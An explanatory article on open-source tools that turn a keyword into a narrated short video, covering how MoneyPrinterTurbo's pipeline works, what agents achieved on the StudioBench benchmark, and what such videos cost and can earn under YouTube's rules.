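# Open-source tools that turn a keyword into a narrated video, and the spam they make possible

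## What are keyword-to-video tools, and where did they come from?

A keyword-to-video pipeline is a program that turns a topic or keyword into a finished, narrated short video. The user types a few words, such as "why exercise?", and gets back a file with a spoken script, changing pictures, subtitles and background music. It is called a pipeline because it runs a series of separate services that each do one job, and passes each result to the next service.

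The most popular free example is MoneyPrinterTurbo, which a developer with the username harry0703 publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to the project's GitHub page, the user only has to supply a topic or keyword. The program makes either vertical videos of 1080 by 1920 pixels, which suit phone feeds such as YouTube Shorts and TikTok, or widescreen ones. Users can also choose the voice, the subtitle font, the music volume and how long each clip stays on screen. The program runs on an ordinary computer with four processor cores and no graphics card. Its Chinese documentation, which GitHub Trending+'s *harry0703 / MoneyPrinterTurbo* reproduces, includes demonstration videos whose titles translate as "The role of money", "Why exercise?" and "What is the meaning of life?"

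MoneyPrinterTurbo can also make several videos from one request. Its documentation presents this batch mode as a way to choose the best one, but users can keep the others too.

### The terms

Most parts of such a program are ordinary products made for other purposes. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT, writes the script and usually the title and the search terms for footage. Text-to-speech (TTS) software reads the script aloud in a synthetic voice. The pictures may be stock footage, ready-made clips that libraries such as Pexels and Pixabay license for reuse, or they may come from a video generation model, an AI model that creates moving images. The programs covered here are open source, so anyone can download, read, change and run the code without paying the author, although some of the services they use charge money.

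Three other terms describe what people do with the videos, and everyday usage tends to blur them. A faceless channel is one whose maker never appears on screen. It may or may not use AI. Someone who narrates battle maps in her own voice, for example, runs a faceless channel. AI slop is low-quality AI-made content that people produce in bulk to collect views. Each study defines it differently, so a figure for "slop" means little without its definition. Spam is bulk content that people publish to exploit a platform's distribution or payments, with or without AI, so a network of accounts that reposts stolen clips all day is publishing spam.

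Monetisation means that a platform shares advertising or other revenue with a channel. Demonetisation ends the payments but leaves the videos up.

A teacher who uses MoneyPrinterTurbo once to turn a lesson into a two-minute summary has made neither slop nor spam. But the software makes both easier to produce, and the same video could be slop, spam or neither, depending on how many similar videos are uploaded alongside it.

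### Three families of tool

The free tools differ most in where their pictures come from.

Some tools assemble stock clips. These include MoneyPrinterTurbo and short-video-maker, a smaller project that combines a synthetic voice, captions, music and background clips. According to its documentation on Glama's *Short Video Maker MCP* page, short-video-maker does not create footage from scratch. In a stock-clip video, the script and voice are synthetic, but the pictures are usually footage that a person shot with a camera. Anyone who counts "AI videos" by looking for AI-made images will probably miss these videos.

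Other tools generate the pictures. Pixelle-Video writes a script from a topic, then illustrates each sentence with an AI-generated image or a clip from a video generation model such as WAN 2.1, according to its documentation, which is mirrored on CNB's *Pixelle-Video* page. A newer project, huobao-drama, is meant for fiction. According to the tagline on Star History's *chatfire-AI/huobao-drama* page, it turns one sentence into a complete short drama, automating every step from script to finished film.

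Recutting tools start from an existing video, so strictly speaking they are not keyword-to-video tools. VideoLingo, for example, cuts and translates subtitles and can dub the result into another language, according to Star History's *Huanshere/VideoLingo* page. Others cut podcasts, webinars and livestreams into vertical clips. They are relevant here because their output appears in the same feeds, and a viewer who complains about mass-produced video can't tell which kind of program made it.

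The borders are loose. MoneyPrinterTurbo accepts the user's own clips in place of stock footage, and Pixelle-Video gained a similar option in December 2025.

### From Reddit bots to AI agents

Automatic story videos are older than ChatGPT. RedditVideoMakerBot, which turns posts from the discussion site Reddit into videos with a single command, dates back to May 2022, according to Star History's *elebumm/RedditVideoMakerBot* page. It didn't need an LLM because it used posts by Reddit's users as its scripts.

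ShortGPT replaced those users with a language model. A developer with the username RayVentura created it on 27 June 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and labelled it an experimental framework for automating YouTube Shorts and TikTok channels. The project's documentation, ShortGPT's *Opensource AI Content Automation Framework*, describes the parts that later tools shared: automated editing, voiceovers in several languages, and internet searches for images and footage.

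MoneyPrinter came next. A developer with the username FujiwaraChoki created it on 31 January 2024. The user gives it a topic, and it makes a YouTube Short using MoviePy, a library for editing video with code. It quickly became popular. Star History's *FujiwaraChoki/MoneyPrinter* page lists it as first among GitHub's daily trending projects on 9, 10 and 11 February.

Two descendants followed within six weeks. FujiwaraChoki started MoneyPrinterV2 on 12 February 2024, the day after that run at the top ended, and Ecosyste.ms lists it as a separate entry. harry0703 created MoneyPrinterTurbo on 11 March, according to Ecosyste.ms, and advertised it to the existing audience in a post on MoneyPrinterV2's GitHub *Issues* page. The post, closed on 13 March, announced an optimised version with support for Chinese. MoneyPrinterTurbo's documentation credits MoneyPrinter as its basis and includes thanks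 to the original author. MoneyPrinterTurbo reorganises and extends MoneyPrinter's code and adds a web page so that people can use it without typing commands.

A later project, David Gyori's short-video-maker, was released on 15 April 2025, according to Playbooks' *Short Video Maker MCP server* page. It takes text rather than just a topic, and it supports the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI agents operate other software. An agent can therefore write the text and order the video without human involvement. Pixelle-Video's update log goes back to 18 November 2025, and that day's entry already includes batch creation.

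The newest step is to have the agent run the whole production. According to TMTPost's *一夜收获3000颗星，AI视频的“龙虾时刻”降临了？*, OpenMontage appeared in March 2026 but became popular only in late June, after its creator, calesthio, turned it from a framework into a working tool. When a user asks for, say, a 60-second explainer on black holes, the agent searches the web, writes a script and a shot list, estimates the cost and waits for approval. Then it gathers or generates pictures, adds voice and music, edits the video, and checks the result for black frames and faulty subtitles. The program fixes the order of the stages but not the choice of AI model for each shot. The user can also paste in a link to a short video and ask for one with the same rhythm on a different subject.

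OpenMontage doesn't fit neatly into any of the three families. According to QbitAI's *持续霸榜Github的是一个AI视频剪辑项目* (2026), coding assistants such as Claude Code run its twelve production pipelines, and the pictures can come from NASA, Wikimedia, Pexels and other open collections as well as from video generation models.

### How the main tools compare

The table gives MoneyPrinter's two descendants in place of the original.

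| Tool | Input | Source of pictures | Voice | Automatic upload | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShortGPT | Topic or script | Images and footage from the internet | TTS, several languages | None described | MIT |
| MoneyPrinterTurbo | Topic, keyword or own script | Stock footage or own clips | TTS, choice of services | None described as of May 2026 | MIT |
| MoneyPrinterV2 | Topic area | AI-made images | TTS | Yes, YouTube and TikTok | AGPL-3.0 |
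| short-video-maker | Text | Stock footage (Pexels) | TTS | None described | MIT |
| Pixelle-Video | Topic or own script | AI-made images or video, or own files | TTS, including cloned voices | None described | Apache-2.0 |

Summaries of these projects are least reliable about uploading. MoneyPrinterTurbo produces a video file, which a person or other software has to post. Its documentation listed YouTube upload as a planned feature in November 2025, and the Chinese version from late May 2026 describes no upload step. Yet RepoHot, a site that summarizes popular GitHub projects, says the program can publish to several platforms with one click.

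According to a description on techfordev, MoneyPrinterV2 publishes videos through Selenium, a tool that operates a web browser as a human visitor would. For spam, this difference matters more than the source of the pictures, because a MoneyPrinterTurbo user who wants to run fifty accounts still has to upload each video by hand or find a second program to do it.

The MIT, Apache-2.0 and AGPL-3.0 licences govern copying of the software, and none restricts what sort of videos people make with it, or how many. MIT and Apache-2.0 let anybody reuse the code, including in commercial products, on light conditions. RecCloud, a multimedia company, already runs a free online video generator based on MoneyPrinterTurbo for people who find the installation too hard. AGPL-3.0 also requires anyone who offers a modified version to users over a network to share the modified code with them.

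### What the makers say the tools are for

MoneyPrinterV2 has the frankest statement of purpose. The copy of its documentation on GitLink's *MoneyPrinter V2* page describes it as "An Application that automates the process of making money online". Video is only one part of this. FujiwaraChoki filed the project under the labels "money" and "outreach" as well as "youtube" and "twitter", and techfordev describes functions for affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, and for email outreach to businesses. The documentation also has a disclaimer that the project is for educational purposes only and that the author accepts no responsibility for misuse. An application for making money online is not obviously a teaching aid, and the disclaimer reads more like protection for the author than a description of the expected user.

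The other makers are more modest, or at least less specific. ShortGPT's label, "channel automation", concerns the running of a channel and not just the making of a video. In MoneyPrinterTurbo's documentation, harry0703 describes what the program produces and gives no reason for wanting it; apart from the inherited name, there is no promise of income. (Whether these videos earn anything is a separate matter from what the tools are called.)

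Gyori's project is billed as a free alternative to video generation that needs expensive graphics processors or paid services. Its labels on Beam's *gyoridavid/short-video-maker* page include "faceless-video" and "instagram-reels-automation". The project is also promotional, since the YouTube channel AI Agents A-Z released the code and the documentation invites readers to join a community with premium content.

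In a post on Broadwise's *Pixelle-Video* page, the tool's makers recall that producing short marketing videos meant stitching together scripts, image prompts and voiceovers, often with costly subscription tools, so they built their own system and then opened it to everyone. The documentation is aimed at a much wider public. It promises "zero editing experience", and its sample videos include one on wellness tips and another titled "Side Hustle Money Making".

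These statements are evidence of what the developers hoped for or thought would attract users, but only weak evidence of how people use the tools. For example, a marketing team can use MoneyPrinterV2 to make one honest product video, and a spammer can use Pixelle-Video to make videos in bulk.

### How popular are they?

Any registered GitHub user can give a project a star with one click, and the number of stars is a public measure of the project's popularity. HelloGitHub, a site that recommends open-source projects, listed 144,009 stars for MoneyPrinterTurbo in mid-November 2026. The original MoneyPrinter had about 14,200 on 22 November, about a tenth as many.

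The latest counts for the other projects are older. MoneyPrinterV2 was at 29,700 on 16 April 2026, according to Star History's *FujiwaraChoki/MoneyPrinterV2* page, and RedditVideoMakerBot was at 11,400 a day earlier. RepoHot's *Pixelle-Video* page, from about June, lists 21,800 for that project. QbitAI reported that OpenMontage collected 15,400 within days around the start of July. Undated pages list ShortGPT at 6,682 (SourcePulse's *ShortGPT by RayVentura*) and short-video-maker at about 1,200 (DEV.co's *short-video-maker*).

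Published star counts for MoneyPrinterTurbo vary widely, mainly because the total has grown so fast. The project had 6,799 stars on 1 April 2024, three weeks after it began, according to an early snapshot on Ecosyste.ms, and 26,797 in May 2025. In late May 2026 GitHub Trending+ showed 58,800, with 1,064 of them added in a single day. At that pace, accurate counts taken a month apart would differ by about 30,000. The total passed 100,000 around August, which DonanımHaber's *"Para Basma Makinesi" GitHub'da fırtınalar estiriyor* reported to Turkish readers as the success of a "money-printing machine". Well over half of the project's stars came in the six months before mid-November 2026, although by then the pace had slowed to about 340 a day.

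Charts of GitHub stars can also mislead, because some trackers build them by counting each star as it happens. OSS Insight found that a change in GitHub's public feed had made it miss a large share of these events since mid-2025, and it suspended the rankings that depended on them. The totals it reads directly from each project were unaffected, so they are more reliable.

Even a correct star count measures interest, not use. TechTarget's *What repos are trending on GitHub* explains that people star a project to bookmark it, to show that they like it or to thank its author, and warns that any ranking based on attention can be manipulated. Starring a project takes one click, but making a video with MoneyPrinterTurbo requires installing the software and obtaining access keys for an LLM and a footage library. Beginners find this difficult, according to the project's documentation. Presumably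 many of the 144,009 stars came from people who never completed the setup.

Star counts can also understate use, since somebody who uses RecCloud's online version may never have visited GitHub. Playbooks, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, listed 525 stars for short-video-maker and 2,500 downloads, some of which may have been automated. That is almost five downloads for every star. Stars also don't measure how many videos each person makes. Someone who runs the batch mode every night adds at most one star, the same as someone who read the description, liked the idea and closed the page.

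## How does the software turn a keyword into a finished video?

MoneyPrinterTurbo passes text and files between a language model, a speech service and a stock library, then edits the results together. It makes very little of the video itself, which is why ghtrends titled its June 2026 assessment of the project *A video assembly line, not a video model*.

The code is public, so anyone can see what each stage does. Copies that predate version 1.3.2, which came out around July 2026, go through the stages in this order:

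| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Topic, language, number of paragraphs | Plain text for the voice | Empty reply or supplier error; generic text |
| Search terms | Topic and script | Five short English phrases | Phrases too vague for a stock library |
| Narration | Script, voice, speed | Audio file and word timings | Speech service refuses the request; voice and script in different languages |
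| Subtitles | Script, with word timings or audio | Timed text file | Missing or badly timed lines |
| Footage | Search terms, video shape, narration length | Downloaded clips | Clips that don't fit the words; failed downloads |
| Cutting | Clips, narration length | One continuous run of pictures | Crashes while joining clips; repeated shots |
| Final render | Pictures, narration, subtitles, music | Finished video file | A valid file but a poor video |

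Several much-discussed complaints in the project's issue history concern the voice stage, according to ghtrends, including cases in which the speech service refused the request. Another is that joining the clips doesn't work at all on some computers. But issue histories over-represent crashes, because users rarely write to the developer about a video that is merely dull or has the wrong pictures. Agentpedia's *moneyprinterturbo ai short video generator guide* warns about videos that play properly but have mismatched footage, generic narration or repeated clips.

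### Script and search terms

The software inserts the user's topic into a ready-made prompt with eight rules, nearly all of them about form. The model must start without a greeting, leave out titles and formatting, avoid labels such as "narrator", and write in the language of the topic. By default, the script is a single paragraph. The prompt sets no word count and doesn't require sources. Users who already have a script can paste it in and skip this stage.

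Before converting the script to speech, the program deletes asterisks, hash signs and anything in brackets. With most of the supported language models, it first joins the reply into one line, then deletes everything from the first opening bracket to the last closing one. A script with one bracketed aside in its second sentence and another near the end would also lose all the text between them.

A second request then gives the language model the topic and the script, and asks for five search terms of one to three words. Each term must include the main subject and be in English, whatever the language of the video. The terms cover the video as a whole rather than particular sentences, which greatly affects the pictures.

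This stage also has a bug. If the second request fails, perhaps because the user's account has run out of credit, the run should stop, but the code passes the error message along as if it were the list of terms. The footage stage then searches the stock library for each character of the message in turn, starting with "E", "r", "r", "o". If the library returns enough clips for single letters, the user gets a finished video with arbitrary pictures.

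### Why the narration sets the length

The speech service turns the script into an audio file. The program measures the file's length, rounds it up to a whole second, and uses the result as the target length for the visuals.

The program cuts the pictures to match the speech, rather than fitting a script to a fixed length, because few viewers will notice whether a stock clip of a beach stops after four seconds or five, but a sentence that breaks off halfway is an obvious fault. The user therefore controls the length only indirectly, by asking for more paragraphs, changing the speed of the voice or supplying a script. The documentation listed a choice between short, medium and long videos as a planned feature.

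### Two ways to time the subtitles

Every subtitle line needs a start and end time. MoneyPrinterTurbo can get these times from the speech service or work them out from the audio.

In the usual method, called "edge" in the settings, the timings arrive together with the voice. GitCode's *MoneyPrinterTurbo 字幕生成实战*, a Chinese walk-through of the code, explains that the voice service sends the audio in small pieces and, between them, "word boundary" messages that give each word's start time and length. If "Rome" begins 2.1 seconds in and lasts 0.4 seconds, the program reads both numbers from the message and doesn't have to analyze the sound. It stores the timings during the narration stage and later combines them with the script to make subtitle lines. This is fast and takes almost no computing power, but the quality can vary, according to the documentation.

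The alternative is Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI. It transcribes the finished audio file and records when each phrase occurs. It needs no timings from the speech service, so it works with any clear recording. But it is slower, and the model file is about 3 GB, according to GitCode. Speech recognition also makes mistakes, especially with names, so the program corrects the transcript against the original script. According to the documentation, this method is the more reliable one.

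If the "edge" method produces no subtitle file, the program switches to Whisper automatically. If there is still no usable file, the program makes the video without subtitles. Most other failures stop the run.

### How the program chooses its pictures

For each of the five search terms, the program takes up to 20 results from Pexels or 50 from Pixabay. It keeps only clips that last at least as long as the longest shot the user allows, which is five seconds by default. Pexels clips must also have exactly the right dimensions. For Pixabay clips, the program checks the width but not the orientation, so a widescreen clip can end up in a vertical video with black bars above and below.

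The program checks only each clip's length and size in pixels, and relies on the library's search engine for the rest of the selection. It doesn't examine what a clip shows.

The default mode then shuffles the results of all five searches together and downloads clips until their total length exceeds the narration's. It cuts each clip into five-second segments, shuffles those too, and joins them until they cover the narration. One long clip can therefore supply several shots, and another may go unused. If there isn't enough footage, the program repeats what it has.

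A sequential mode skips the shuffling and uses the opening seconds of each clip. The clips follow the order of the search terms, not of the sentences, so this mode doesn't match the pictures to the story. In a short video, the first search may well return enough clips to fill the running time, in which case the program never uses clips from the other four searches.

### An illustration: 56 seconds on the Roman Republic

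Suppose that a user enters "Why did the Roman Republic fall?", the model writes 140 words, and the voice speaks 150 words a minute. (These are round numbers for the sake of the example, not measurements.)

The narration lasts 140 ÷ 150 = 0.933 minutes, or 56 seconds. Eleven five-second clips would cover only 55 seconds, so the program needs twelve, which last 60 seconds. The code doesn't trim the last clip, so for the final four seconds the viewer sees footage and hears music but no voice. Later versions handle this differently, adding a small safety margin to the duration to prevent incomplete videos, according to the release notes for *harry0703/MoneyPrinterTurbo v1.3.2*.

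The picture changes every five seconds, whether or not the sentence has finished.

The search terms for those twelve clips could be "Roman Republic", "Roman senate", "Roman soldiers", "Rome ruins" and "Rome fall". No footage exists of the senate in the first century BC, so a stock library can only return modern Rome, actors in costume, or other clips with matching labels. "Rome ruins" probably leads to tourists at the Colosseum, which opened about a century after the Republic ended. "Rome fall" might return yellow leaves along the Tiber, because "fall" also means autumn. The software shuffles the clips, so the leaves could appear during the sentence about Julius Caesar's murder.

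A more precise term would help in some cases. A library may well have footage of a "Julius Caesar statue", because people can film one today. But abstract ideas such as "Roman corruption" have no obvious picture, and ghtrends found that abstract or niche scripts often get only loosely related footage. According to ghtrends, this is a limit of the design that no future release can remove.

SourcePulse's *MoneyPrinterTurbo-Extended* page describes a modified version of the program that may do slightly better, because it compares the meaning of the text with the available clips instead of choosing clips at random. This should place the autumn leaves where they fit the narration, or leave them out, but it can't supply a shot of the senate if the library doesn't have one.

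### No stage checks whether the script is true

Suppose also that the model writes that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the river that marked the border of his province, in 59 BC instead of 49 BC. The program has several chances to catch the mistake.

The script stage rejects a reply only if it is empty or contains an error message, so a script that says "59 BC" instead of "49 BC" passes. The search-term stage uses the script without checking it, and the speech service reads the wrong date aloud. If Whisper makes the subtitles, a correction step compares them with the script, but it treats the script as the standard. Even if Whisper somehow wrote "49 BC", this step would tend to change it to "59 BC". The remaining stages check only that clips and files exist, so the finished video gives the wrong date in both the narration and the subtitles.

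The code contains no fact-check, and the documentation doesn't list one as a feature. When Google's Gemini writes the script, the code sets a content filter for harassment, hate speech, sexual material and dangerous content, but not for factual errors such as a wrong date. The filter blocks only text that Google's system rates as highly likely to be harmful.

A user can do the checking instead, because the program can stop after the script, the search terms, the narration, the subtitles or the downloads and return what it has made so far. Agentpedia recommends treating the tool as a "draft factory" by making several versions, editing the script, replacing weak clips, checking the licences and publishing only the good versions. This is sensible advice, but the software doesn't require anyone to follow it.

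### Music, rendering and the missing graphics card

Unless the user chooses otherwise, the program picks a random song from a folder that comes with it, lowers the volume and repeats the song if necessary. According to the documentation, some of the supplied music comes from YouTube videos, and users should delete it if there are copyright problems. The soundtrack may therefore not be free to reuse, even if the stock clips are.

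The final render removes any sound that came with the clips, adds the narration and music, and draws the subtitles onto the pictures.

None of this needs a graphics card. Graphics cards are useful for running large AI models, but here the language model and the speech service normally run on their suppliers' computers, and the footage already exists. The user's machine only has to resize, join and compress video, which an ordinary processor can do. Running the language model or Whisper at home gives it much more work.

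The program joins video segments inefficiently. It saves each segment separately, then adds them one at a time, compressing the growing video again after each addition. This avoids filling the computer's memory, but producing the one-minute Roman example requires compressing about 505 seconds of video: 60 for the separate segments, 385 for the eleven joins, and 60 for the final render.

### Batches, timetables and uploads

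Batch mode produces several versions of one video. When a user asks for three videos on the Roman Republic, the program writes one script, records one narration, and uses both in all three. It downloads three times as much footage as it would for a single video, shuffles it separately for each version, and may choose different music. Somebody who posted all three would therefore be posting near-duplicates.

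Thirty videos with different scripts require thirty tasks, but a person doesn't have to enter them by hand. MoneyPrinterTurbo has both a web page and an interface that lets other software submit topics and collect the results. According to Agentpedia, the program keeps track of each task. *harry0703/MoneyPrinterTurbo v1.3.2* added a list of tasks with their progress and a button to repeat an old task with the same settings. It also extended the commands for running the program without the web page and added a "skill", a set of instructions that lets an AI agent operate it.

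MoneyPrinterTurbo's documentation doesn't describe a built-in scheduler, but every common operating system can start a program at set times. A list of topics and a daily scheduled job would be enough to produce a new video each morning without supervision.

A post also needs a title and usually a description, and language models write these too. In the original MoneyPrinter, according to Mintlify's *script generation*, the model writes a catchy title designed for search engines, a short description based on the script, and six keywords. MoneyPrinterTurbo's interface offers a similar function for social media posts.

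The highlights for version 1.3.2 still don't mention an upload function. MoneyPrinterV2 uploads through browser automation, which tends to break when a website changes its layout because the program looks for buttons and text fields that may have moved.

### Tools that make their own pictures

Pixelle-Video generates pictures sentence by sentence instead of searching for footage, so a line about the Roman senate can appear with a picture of the Roman senate. ModelScope's *Singularity Cinema* works similarly. Its language model writes a script and a storyboard (a shot-by-shot plan), and other models then produce the voice, the images and, if the user wants them, video clips.

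Generating the pictures solves the problem of the autumn leaves but creates others. Image and video generation models need graphics processors, which the user must own or pay someone else to run. The pictures can now contain factual errors too. Stock footage of the Colosseum may be irrelevant to the Republic, but it shows the real Colosseum. A generated scene of the Roman senate can have the wrong clothes, the wrong building and senators whose faces change between shots, and a viewer might take it for a historical reconstruction.

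In both designs, the programmer sets the order of the steps in advance. The script always comes first, and the program never redoes a shot based on how the video turned out.

### Agents that choose their own steps

Newer systems let a language model plan the work. *VideoAgent* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that edits material the user supplies, with more than thirty tools for jobs such as finding the beat in music, imitating a voice or matching lips to speech. It is not a keyword-to-video tool, but it handles two of MoneyPrinterTurbo's weak points differently.

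VideoAgent chooses footage for each shot based on what the footage shows. It first writes a description of every shot it wants, then converts the descriptions and sample frames from the available footage into lists of numbers. The models that do this are trained to give similar numbers to a sentence and a picture with similar content. For each shot, VideoAgent takes the clip whose numbers are closest to the description's, and a model that can interpret video selects the best few seconds.

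The other is the fixed order of work. VideoAgent drafts a plan that links tools together, then checks it for loops, in which two tools each wait for the other's result, and for linked pairs of tools that can't work together. It also measures how much of the request the plan covers. If a user asks for four things and the chosen tools can do three, the coverage is 0.75. The language model uses the list of defects to revise the plan, and the cycle repeats until no defects remain or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

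Zhou and colleagues got a successful plan in 87 to 95% of cases with four language models. Asking the same models to reason step by step produced one in 65 to 80%. These figures measure only whether the plan was sound. Human raters scored the finished videos 4% lower across six categories than videos made by people.

### What agents achieved on StudioBench

In *StudioBench*, the most recent broad test, published in November, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models 160 film-making tasks, each starting from only a written request. The tasks covered eight genres, including advertisements, educational videos, documentaries and music videos. The researchers did not test MoneyPrinterTurbo or any other program covered so far, so the results show what current models can do with good tools, not what people now upload.

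Each task gives the agent a short brief, a required length between one and three minutes, and an aspect ratio. The agent has 33 tools for generating pictures and video, making speech, music and sound effects, editing, checking its work and searching the web. It can make up to 200 tool calls and has four or eight hours, depending on the length of the film. The instructions explain the tools and give tips on using them, but don't include a plan for a whole film. All seven models used the same video generation model, which makes clips of five or eight seconds, so differences in the results come mainly from how the agents directed it.

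One brief asks for an advertisement in which an electric shaver assembles itself in a futuristic laboratory. Xu and colleagues turned this brief into a checklist of eleven requirements, such as a length of 60 to 65 seconds, a waterproof test at the end and no human voice. The agents never saw the checklists. Another AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged the films against them and looked for 73 kinds of defect in picture, sound and timing. An agent that delivered no film scored zero for that brief.

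| Model | Score out of 100 | Tool uses per film (median) | Minutes per film (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.2 | 160 | 125 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 92.0 | 140 | 79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.8 | 127 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.3 | 150 | 81 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 86.9 | 54 | 47 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 83.9 | 97 | 79 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 63.4 | 76 | 66 |

The agents delivered 1,063 films in 1,120 attempts, and the average film met 98.1% of its requirements. MiMo scored low mostly because it never finished a quarter of its tasks. Its completed films must have averaged about 85, slightly above Qwen's overall score.

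The AI judge may not be reliable, especially since it comes from the same family as one of the models it rated. Three people also rated films from 116 of the tasks, and their average ratings put all seven models in the same order as the judge did. The correlation was 0.997, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares only seven averages, one of which is far below the rest. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between Claude and Gemini, whose scores were very close. All the models also ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, which might have suited Claude a little better than the others.

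Without a template, the agents settled on roughly the same process. Most made still images before video, looked at the generated clips, mixed the sound and inspected the film before delivery. They differed in how much work they discarded. For one fantasy comedy, Claude used its tools 171 times and discarded 36 alternatives, while MiMo used them 76 times and discarded none. Across the seven models, those that discarded more tended to score higher, but extra tool use by itself had little connection with quality.

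Viewers would notice most of the remaining faults. Sound and picture were out of sync in 32.9% of the films, and characters changed their appearance in 19.1%. In 42.1%, the pacing followed the clip lengths the video model happens to produce, much as MoneyPrinterTurbo changes the picture every five seconds.

Like MoneyPrinterTurbo, agents tend to check that the video file exists without checking whether the film came out right. They recovered from 80 to 90% of the errors that a tool reported, but often missed problems that caused no error message. In four silent films by MiMo, the final mixing step had set the volume to zero. Each time, the agent looked at some frames or confirmed that the file existed, then delivered the film without checking the sound.

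The agents have an advantage over the fixed pipelines in factual accuracy. Under StudioBench's instructions, they must search the web before they write the narration for an educational video, a documentary or a product film, and OpenMontage's agents do similar research. But StudioBench scores only meaning, picture, sound, and the match between picture and sound, not accuracy. Its checklists contain only what the brief explicitly asks for, so a documentary could misdate Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon by ten years and still meet every requirement.

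## What does a video cost, and can it earn money?

A one-minute video made from stock clips costs about six cents if its maker pays for every service, and almost nothing if the maker uses free ones. It can earn back the six cents with few views if the channel qualifies for payment.

### The cost of 56 seconds

Take the 56-second video on the Roman Republic again. It needs a script, a voice, footage and some computer time.

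Companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and writes 2,500, most of them reasoning that never reaches the script. In August 2026 Google charged $0.75 per million tokens read and $3.75 per million written for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the script and search terms would cost one cent. Both prices double on 1 January 2027. At the July prices in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the same work on its cheaper model would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

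Google bills 25 tokens per second of speech at $20 per million tokens, so a 56-second narration uses 1,400 tokens and costs 2.8 cents. Pexels and Pixabay don't charge for their clips.

The computer time is harder to price. yaohehe (2026) ran MoneyPrinterTurbo with a free voice service on a rented server with four processor cores and no graphics card. yaohehe gave the rent as $6 a month, which looks too low for a machine of that size. If the rent were $50 a month, a video that takes the server 15 minutes to make would cost just under two cents.

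The pictures make the difference between a cheap video and an expensive one:

| Cost of a 56-second video | Stock clips | Ten AI-made images | Veo 3.1 Lite | Veo 3.1 Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script and search terms | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Voice | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Pictures | $0 | $0.34 | $4.48 | $22.40 |
| Computer time | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Total | $0.06 | $0.40 | $4.54 | $22.46 |

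The last two columns use Google's 1080p prices for Veo, its video generation model, which are 8 cents a second for the Lite version and 40 cents for the standard one. These costs apply if the maker keeps every clip. Discarding half of the clips doubles the cost of the footage.

Google offers free access to Gemini 3.7 Flash and to its speech model, within limits, but not to Veo. A hobbyist with a home computer can therefore make stock-clip videos for free, but has to pay for generated video unless they own a suitable graphics card. Generated video is getting cheaper, though. Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut* reported a drop from 40 to 15 cents a second for Veo 3 Fast, and Google now charges 12 cents or less.

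Human production has no standard price. A student named Garilao, who makes AI-generated comedy videos, spends one or two hours on each, according to MPR News (2025). At $15 an hour, that would be $15 to $30 of labour per video, even with AI doing the drawing and animation.

*This 22-year-old college dropout with an AI powered YouTube empire* (Roytburg, 2025) profiles Adavia Davis, who runs a network of mostly AI-generated faceless channels. His partner built a private program, TubeGen, that automates nearly every step of production. It makes history documentaries for people to fall asleep to, which run up to six hours and cost as little as $60 each. A six-hour video at that price costs about 17 cents a minute, which is between the stock-clip and still-image estimates in the table and provides a rough check on them.

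### How many views pay for a video?

A video breaks even when

average views × revenue per thousand views ÷ 1,000 > cost per video.

Payment records for Davis's network amount to about $700,000 a year in revenue. He told Roytburg that his videos get about 2 million views a day, or 730 million a year. That is 96 cents, or roughly a dollar, per thousand views. This rate relies on Davis's own view count, since a reporter saw records only for the revenue.

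Short videos earn much less. *YouTube Monetization Requirements 2027* (2026), from a company that sells services to YouTube channels, puts revenue per thousand views on Shorts at 3 to 14% of the figure for long videos, based on 274 channels. At that rate, Davis's dollar per thousand views would shrink to between 3 and 14 cents. This is a rough estimate, because his network isn't typical and its average may include some short videos.

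| Type of video | Cost | Views needed at $1 per thousand | At 14 cents | At 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock clips | $0.06 | 60 | 430 | 2,000 |
| AI-made images | $0.40 | 400 | 2,900 | 13,000 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | $4.54 | 4,500 | 32,000 | 151,000 |
| Veo 3.1 Standard | $22.46 | 22,500 | 160,000 | 749,000 |

### Getting paid at all

The calculation assumes that every view earns money, but a new channel earns nothing from its views because YouTube shares advertising revenue only with members of its Partner Program. YouTube may still run advertisements on non-members' videos, in which case it keeps all the revenue.

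The thresholds are about to rise, as YouTube announced in August 2026:

| What the channel wants | Until 31 January 2027 | From 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| To join through long videos | 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year | 1,000 subscribers and 8,000 hours |
| To join through Shorts | 1,000 subscribers and 10 million views in 90 days | 1,000 subscribers and 20 million views |
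| To keep earning from Shorts | No minimum number of views | 10 million views in the previous 90 days |

Existing members don't have to meet the new entry requirements, but the check in the last row applies to them too. According to PPC Land, YouTube will repeat it every month. A channel that fails the check stays in the program and still earns from long videos.

At 3 to 14 cents per thousand views, a newcomer gives up roughly $300 to $1,400 on the 10 million Shorts views that a channel needs today before its first payment. Reaching 10 million in 90 days takes an average of 111,000 views per video for somebody who posts one a day, or about 5,600 for somebody who posts twenty.

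Long videos are another way to qualify. Views in the Shorts feed don't count towards the 4,000 hours, but views of widescreen videos do, even short ones. A 56-second widescreen video would need about 257,000 complete viewings to reach the total, while a six-hour documentary would need 667. The time counts even if viewers are asleep, and Davis said viewers of such documentaries often are.

A channel that reaches a threshold must still pass a review, which typically takes about a month. The review covers the whole channel, and YouTube can refuse or later withdraw payment for mass-produced content. Under the rules in force in June 2026, YouTube could also withhold money already earned and close related channels.

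Stock-clip videos can still make money despite this risk because each costs only six cents to make. If they average 1,000 views each and earn a dollar per thousand, the maker could lose 94% of the revenue to closures and refusals and still cover that cost. At 10 cents per thousand, a plausible rate for Shorts, the maker could lose 40%. A maker who pays for Veo 3.1 Lite would lose money at either rate, even without any enforcement.

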